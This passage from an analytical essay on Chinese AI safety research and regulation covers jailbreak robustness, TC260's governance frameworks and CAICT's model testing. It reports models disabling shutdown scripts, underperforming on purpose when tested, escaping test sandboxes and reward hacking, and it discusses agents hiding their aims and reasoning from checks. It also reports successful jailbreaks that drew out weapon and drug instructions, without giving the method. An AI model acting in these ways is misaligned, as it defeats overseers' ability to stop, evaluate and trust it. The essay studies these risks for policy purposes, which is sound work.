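Rohin Shah disagreed with the ranking. He understood Critch to think that these incentives would mostly take care of robustness and preference learning, while governance would be much harder. Shah had estimated a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI systems that don't try to do what people want, if nobody concerned about the long term intervened, and his estimate was that low mainly because of the same incentives. He therefore thought that he and Critch might agree about the incentives and differ mostly over governance, where Shah was a lot more optimistic.

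Shah has the stronger argument, at least about what follows from the incentives. Even if companies removed nine-tenths of a risk for their own reasons, the remainder could be worth more effort than most other problems. Critch's declining neglect scores indicate that more people will work on robustness, but not whether they will eliminate the risk.

Critch also gives a reason to value robustness research more than his score suggests. He thinks technical work helps most by showing that companies can meet a demand before governments impose it, because otherwise companies can claim that it's impossible. For example, now that FAR.AI has found such large differences between leading models in jailbreak defence, a company whose model is easy to jailbreak can hardly say that nobody could do better. Critch didn't score adversarial robustness separately, and by his own standard it might have scored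 higher than 1/10.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Another doubt about robustness research is whether better scores show improved safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Safetywashing* for many kinds of safety research. They combined each model's results on general tests into a single capability score, then measured how closely that score correlated with results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was strong for many of the benchmarks, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

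Scores on older language tests with adversarially altered wording tended to rise with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks did not follow capability closely. STAIR's improvement on AdvGLUE, one of these older tests, is therefore weaker evidence of a safety gain than its improvement against jailbreaks.

The jailbreak result suggests that making models more capable doesn't automatically make them robust, so developers have to work on robustness deliberately. But a weak correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark relevant to deception or oversight, since a test of whether a chatbot avoids the letter "e" might also correlate weakly with capability.

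### Would companies do it anyway?

Critch's commercial argument is weaker for adversarial robustness than for the kind of robustness he scored. Buyers notice when a car can't drive in snow, but if someone jailbreaks a chatbot and uses its advice to poison strangers, the company's other customers may never notice a fault. FAR.AI's prices suggest that some developers consider preventing jailbreaks worth a lot of money and others don't.

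Chinese developers have done less than the leading American ones. Cognitive Revolution reports that Concordia and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave find Chinese models easier to break than leading American models, though most of the gap would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were left out of the comparison.

In 2025, Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reported that its researchers had needed about five minutes to get DeepSeek-R1 to explain how to make fentanyl, anthrax and napalm. A similarly simple trick worked on Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, though OpenAI had already blocked it long before. DeepSeek said that a separate "risk control system" handled the problem, but the researchers had tested the model on DeepSeek's own website, where that system was presumably running.

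The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, of 857 models from nine Chinese companies. The review found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. It covers releases back to 2021 and doesn't include private tests, so companies could be testing more than they publish. Concordia counts companies instead of releases, which gives a higher share. Five of ten major Chinese developers have published a safety evaluation with at least one recent model.

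This makes it hard to dismiss RealSafe-R1 as work that industry would have done anyway. Whatever its weaknesses, it was an attempt by Tsinghua and RealAI to fix a problem that DeepSeek had left in a model anyone could download. The complaint is stronger when applied to future work. Large companies with established businesses seem to take safety more seriously than startups do, so the startups may catch up on jailbreak defence as they grow, with or without help from universities.

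But companies also have commercial reasons to work on some of the problems that robustness researchers supposedly neglect. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville finds that Chinese developers' technical papers frequently discuss reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task as intended. In a June 2026 paper on rewarding coding agents, Alibaba's Qwen team calls it "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective." An agent that fakes a passing test is a bad product, so Alibaba has a commercial reason to study reward hacking.

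Companies' commercial incentive to fix jailbreaks may be a reason for professors to leave that work to industry, but the same reason applies to reward hacking that customers notice. That would leave universities to study the behaviour that companies have least reason to correct, such as deception that keeps users satisfied.

### Who would have worked on deception instead?

To show that robustness research takes people away from alignment, a critic has to say what those people would otherwise have done. In China, they would often have taken a job unrelated to safety. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, a graduate who worries about AI has few options beyond an underfunded PhD and a handful of positions, and independent safety organizations have basically no money. By contrast, ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give AI safety between $250 million and $600 million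 a year.

China has hundreds of billionaires, so wealth alone doesn't explain the difference. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, mostly from companies, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Donors there favour established causes such as health and education, and Chinese law makes it difficult for foreign money to fill the gap. A Tsinghua student who gave up work on adversarial examples would be unlikely to find a small nonprofit to fund several years of research on deceptive models.

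The competition is more real within a university, because a professor can supervise only so many students, and a student who spends three years on jailbreak benchmarks isn't spending them on oversight. A young researcher in robustness can also write a familiar kind of paper, with an attack, a defence or a benchmark and a table of results, while it is harder to know when a project on goal specification is finished.

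On the other hand, work on robustness can lead researchers to alignment. Yichi Zhang worked on MultiTrust, STAIR and RealSafe-R1 before DeceptionBench. We can't know whether he would have studied deception sooner, or at all, if he had started elsewhere. One career doesn't establish a trend, but he did move in the direction that critics want.

One large institution's decisions may matter more than any single professor's. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database, or about five or six a month at the 2026 rate. It builds its own models, so its safety researchers compete for resources with colleagues who work on capabilities. If deception research there is short of people, capabilities work could be a cause as well as robustness research.

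### Misuse and loss of control in 2026

Concordia AI also tests the models themselves. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Its first such report, on the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 leading developers in several countries and gives an idea of what these terms mean. Concordia measured resistance to 31 jailbreak methods and treated dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on the honesty test, and 30% scored below 50.

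We would expect this pattern if researchers had put too much effort into jailbreaks and too little into deception, but also if they had divided their effort equally and deception were the harder problem. The earlier comparison with the panda gives some reason to believe that deception is harder, since a deceptive model can pass the check meant to catch it. Misuse safeguards can also improve because companies spend more on filters and monitoring, even if academics don't change what they research.

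The developers in the 2025 report included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the stagnation can't be blamed on what Chinese academics chose to study. A better test would compare developers. If work on robustness crowded out other safety work, those with the strongest jailbreak defences should do worse on loss of control. In the 2025 report, the GPT and Claude families instead had consistently low risk scores in every area, including loss of control. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources to work on both, while a university laboratory with a dozen students may have to choose.

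## What "security and controllability" means

Concordia tests misuse and loss of control separately, but Chinese policy often uses one phrase, *anquan kekong*, for both. Translators render it as "secure and controllable", "safe and controllable" or, as a noun, "security and controllability". An official can use it to describe both a chatbot that avoids banned subjects and an agent that lets people switch it off. We can therefore infer little about alignment from a promise to make AI *anquan kekong* until we know which meaning the speaker intends.

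### Safety, security and three kinds of control

*Anquan* means both safety, which includes protection against accidents, and security, which is protection against enemies. The cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates it as "safety" in the title and as "security" in the committee's full name, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. TC260 is China's main standards committee for AI safety. Mark's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024), a lawyer's summary of the first version, uses "security" in the framework's title.

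*Kekong* means "controllable", but it can be used without specifying who controls what. A hospital robot that delivers medicine could be controllable in three senses. It is under the operator's control if the hospital's managers decide where it goes and what it tells patients, or under the state's control if a ministry writes those rules. It is predictable under attack if it keeps to its route when somebody sticks a misleading pattern on the floor. It is correctable if a nurse can stop it and change its instructions.

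A robot can have one of these properties without the others. One that ignores every attempt to interfere with it is predictable, but the nurse can't stop it. She can still switch off a robot that anyone can confuse with a sticker. Robustness research is mostly about predictability. Alignment researchers also need correctability, because developers have to be able to change a system's goal if they gave it the wrong one.

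A similar phrase, *zizhu kekong*, means "independent and controllable" and concerns reliance on foreign suppliers. A bank that runs a model on Chinese chips and software could be *zizhu kekong* even if the model deceived its auditors. In a speech to the Politburo in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for AI hardware and software that is *zizhu kekong*, and for AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable. The two concerns overlap in Framework 3.0, where TC260 lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software among the security risks of AI.

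### From the national plan to RealAI

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the national strategy for AI, set the aim of "safe, reliable and controllable" development. These words describe the country's AI development as a whole, so "controllable" here mostly means that the state can steer it. The plan also calls for safety certification and ways to test AI products, which is closer to predictability. It came out five years before ChatGPT, and the dangers it discusses are mainly to jobs, privacy, law, ethics and social stability.

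Zhang Bo, Jun Zhu and Hang Su of Tsinghua had a narrower concern in *Toward the Third Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They wrote that the first generation of AI reasoned with symbols, the second learned from data with neural networks, and the third should combine the two. They called for explainable and robust methods, and for AI that is safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible, but they didn't include "controllable" in that list. *Anquan* here seems to mean mainly that a system won't fail when someone alters its input, as we would expect from a group known for its work on adversarial examples. A system that also reasons from knowledge might be harder to fool with an altered image, but it could still pursue the wrong goal.

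RealAI's chief executive, Tian Tian, used the phrase to explain why customers need his company. In TMTPost's mid-2024 article *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*, he said that without safety and controllability "no one will trust or use AI in serious contexts." RealAI then had more than 100 clients in government, finance and other sectors. A bank that hires RealAI presumably wants systems that criminals can't fool, so here too the phrase mostly means predictability. The product Tian was launching checks whether faces in a video stream are real and warns people about AI-generated material while they browse.

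In the same article, Tian said that superintelligence would require a comprehensive safety system and warned that "we may not get another chance" to deal with the problem. He used "AI safety" both for spotting fake faces on video calls and for stopping a very capable system from misleading its developers, but a program that does the first does nothing to achieve the second.

### TC260's three frameworks

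TC260 consults industry experts for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, according to China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024). The regulator is also responsible for online censorship, so the committee's frameworks unsurprisingly deal with content. The frameworks are non-binding guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that updating them every year lets the regulator keep its influence without rushing out binding rules.

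*AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, which TC260 released in September 2024, gives its purpose as preventing and defusing AI safety risks. This report uses the copy of TC260's English text published by SESEC (2024), a European standards project. The risks already involved all three kinds of control. TC260 warned that generated content could threaten "ideological security", that synthetic pictures could get past face recognition, and that attackers could use adversarial examples. It also described a future in which AI becomes uncontrollable. In her talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng pointed out that a draft standard from May 2024 had not specified long-term risks. She thought it remained to be seen whether the framework's frontier risks would reach the final standards.

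Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China reported in 2025 that the finished national standards on AI security still dealt with current harms instead of frontier risks.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) describes a change from a static list of risks to managing a system throughout its life. TC260 also added a guiding principle about trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the new version has five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is and where and how widely people use it. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

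Version 3.0, from September 2026, names *anquan kekong* as a guiding principle and sets the goal of keeping AI under human control at all times. TC260 no longer treats loss of control only as a future possibility. It cites reports of behaviour that also concerns alignment researchers: models disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, did worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. According to TC260, such behaviour makes systems harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations harder to trust.

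The measures for agents come largely from computer security. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary on version 3.0, compares them to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves risky actions, and the operator revokes the agent's credentials when retiring it. These rules can limit the damage even if nobody knows the agent's goals, and they would have been relevant to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But an agent that hides its goals can make a risky action look routine to the person approving it.

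### Three cases

The table shows how fully each text covers three cases: a chatbot gives a user banned political content, a man in specially printed glasses gets past a face-recognition gate, and an agent hides its aims from its developer.

| Text | Banned political content | Fooled face recognition | Agent with hidden aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| National plan, 2017 | Only through broad aims such as social stability | Through product testing and certification | No specific treatment |
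| Zhang Bo, Zhu and Su, 2020 | Outside its subject | Yes, as a lack of robustness | Outside its subject |
| RealAI's Tian, 2024 | Not mentioned | Yes, mainly faked faces | Only in a general warning about superintelligence |
| Framework 1.0, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly, as a future loss of control |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly, with preventing loss of control as a principle |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | Yes | Yes, through robustness and adversarial examples | Yes, with reported cases of deceiving testers |

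The face-recognition gate is the easy case because its owner, the regulator and the people who work behind it all want it to stay shut for the man in the glasses, and the Tsinghua group has the right expertise.

With the chatbot, people disagree about what the rule should forbid. Robustness methods can make a rule harder to get around, whether it forbids instructions for a nerve agent or criticism of a government. TC260's Framework 3.0 describes attackers who bypass a model's guardrails to make it give out "illegal information", a category broad enough to cover both. A developer could use RealSafe-R1's training method to enforce either rule by changing which requests the training examples refuse. A better jailbreak score would then show that the operator had more control over the model, but not that the model was safer for anyone else.

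TC260's treatment of the agent has changed the most between versions. With an agent, the developer needs a way to find out what it is trying to do, and experience building checks that nobody can fool helps little with that.

### Product testing and content control

Critics think the framing turns alignment into censorship and quality control, with "controllable" mostly meaning controlled by the state. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) argues that Chinese models carry the Party's information control and could spread it as other countries adopt them. Wang also objects that the global governance China promotes puts sovereignty and state control first, with little regard for anyone outside government.

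The state's own testers provide some support for the criticism. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety in November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT observed in the report that foreign evaluations tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

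TC260's February 2024 requirements for generative AI services show how such a compliance test can work. The company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A model could therefore pass this part with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, and the company doesn't have to search for the worst one. Robustness researchers have long warned against relying on this kind of average.

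Content control may even make hidden aims harder to find. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek-R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk". The obvious fix is to train the model to keep such material out of its reasoning, but this could teach it to leave other things out too. Testers would then have a less complete record to read when checking whether the model is planning to deceive someone.

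CAICT also tests AI products that companies register. It evaluates them over the summer, and participating companies can receive certificates. The 2026 programme includes AI smartphones and platforms for developing models. ChinAI notes that CAICT has found serious risks but anonymizes most of the results. Failures are the most informative results of a fixed test, but buyers can't act on them without knowing which model failed.

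Still, some of this product testing deals with real dangers. CAICT tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and the models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks. These results concern crime rather than political speech, and a robustness researcher would ask for this kind of evidence.

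Chinese institutions also test for behaviour that has little to do with content or crime. At Shanghai AI Lab, Liu, Yu and colleagues assess frontier risks including strategic deception and self-replication in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). Singer, Elmgren and Guest report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that some evaluations check for answers that China considers harmful to its national image, while others check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. They add that the quality of the work is sometimes unclear.

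In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and model self-awareness to its benchmark. AI Safety in China calls this the most comprehensive overhaul so far, but notes that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. CAICT's original 2024 benchmark had items on seeking power and hostility to humanity, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, yet the results CAICT published in 2025 were about hallucinations and coding models. That record is a reason to give the new categories much less weight than published results.

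### Loss of control as a "medium-low priority"

In its November 2025 report, CAICT also proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries a medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. It gave loss of control over AGI, together with AI becoming self-aware, a "medium-low priority". CAICT considered this risk extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

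Whether this ranking is sensible depends on both the severity and the likelihood of each harm. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a leak has a 50% chance of happening in a given year and would harm 10,000 people, while a loss of control has a 0.1% chance and would harm 100 million. The expected harm is 5,000 people from the leak and 100,000 from the loss of control. The leak would deserve more attention only if the chance of losing control were below one in 20,000, or if work done now would hardly reduce that chance. CAICT might believe that work done now would hardly help, since it's hard to write rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet. But research on the problem could take many years, which is a reason to start before the technology is mature.

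The category was also a poor one, because a regulator who waited for signs of self-awareness would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Those agents didn't need to be AGI or self-aware to get out of their test environment.

Officials were already using a more practical term, "operational loss of control". In May 2026, the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry listed it as a risk of AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Developers have to get better at detecting improper behaviour, intervening in it, blocking it and recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over decisions. Control in this sense means being able to correct a system's behaviour. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, called for particular vigilance about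 frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems outside them. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

The concern has also reached the top of the government. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that, in his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, Xi listed loss of control among the risks to tackle. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that in September a foreign ministry spokesman spoke of keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable" and preventing it from "getting out of control".

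National security is also part of this. The Standard also reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He was worried about models that work as their owners intend, which is a different problem from models that their owners cannot control. A ministry could spend its whole *anquan* budget on Chen's problem without addressing deception.

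Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that outsiders misread China's attitude. She says China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. A guest in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, was less sure, and thought officials had given the subject much higher priority without making up their minds about it.

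Official recognition of loss of control as a risk is useful. A Tsinghua professor who wants to study deceptive agents can now cite a government document that describes the problem, and a company can't easily dismiss it as an American worry. But this recognition has so far brought few duties for developers. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has studied the rules closely, says they don't require developers to have people attack frontier models regularly. In an interview that ChinAI summarizes, she says the system relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. The critics' case is therefore strong on what China tested up to 2025, but weaker on what its regulators have worried about since. If the mandatory standard includes deception, it could do more than any of the frameworks to change what companies test.

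### "Make Safe AI"

One of the stronger objections to treating safety as product testing comes from inside the Chinese system. In *Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World*, an ICML 2026 position paper, Sun, Wang and colleagues from Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua and the University of Science and Technology of China reject patching a finished model after each new threat. This approach, which they call "Make AI Safe", is expensive and fails if the first accident is irreversible. They want to "Make Safe AI", with safety built in from the start.

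Their proposal requires a system to be both resistant and resilient. A resistant system withstands internal and external threats and makes attacks require more resources. A resilient one recovers from attacks, becomes stronger and adapts to new risks. A fast model would handle ordinary situations safely while a slower one analyses unfamiliar dangers and passes on what it learns. In a test environment they call a wind tunnel, an attacker looks for weaknesses and a verifier turns the findings into guidance for the system.

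Sun and colleagues hope to guarantee safety by induction, the method of proof in which a first case and a rule for getting from each case to the next establish all the cases. If *A*<sub>0</sub> is the first version of the system and *A*<sub>*t*</sub> the version after *t* updates, the argument runs

$$\text{Safe}(A_0)\ \text{ and }\ \big[\text{Safe}(A_t)\Rightarrow \text{Safe}(A_{t+1})\ \text{for every } t\big]\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{Safe}(A_t)\ \text{for every } t$$

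The argument is valid, but both premises are very hard to satisfy. Nobody can yet verify that a large language model is safe on every input, so there is no *A*<sub>0</sub> to start from. The second premise has to hold for every update. If each update independently had a 99.9% probability of preserving safety, the chance that a system stayed safe through 1,000 updates would be about 37%. Sun and colleagues include a way to reset and recover the system, which would help if somebody noticed the failure in time.

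Robustness researchers are an obvious fit for the role of attacker in the wind tunnel, but the plan has the same weaknesses as adversarial training. Nine rounds of attack and defence didn't make KataGo robust, even though a finished game of Go has a clear winner. The verifier would have a harder job, because it would have to recognize unsafe behaviour that the system might be hiding. If it missed that behaviour, each round could make the system better at passing the verifier's checks.

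Bowen Zhou, one of the paper's authors, is in a position to act on it. He directs Shanghai AI Lab and, since March 2026, has chaired TC260's new working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, he called for anticipating frontier risks. The priorities TC260 published a few days later include agent safety and safety guardrails, but not deception as a separate item.
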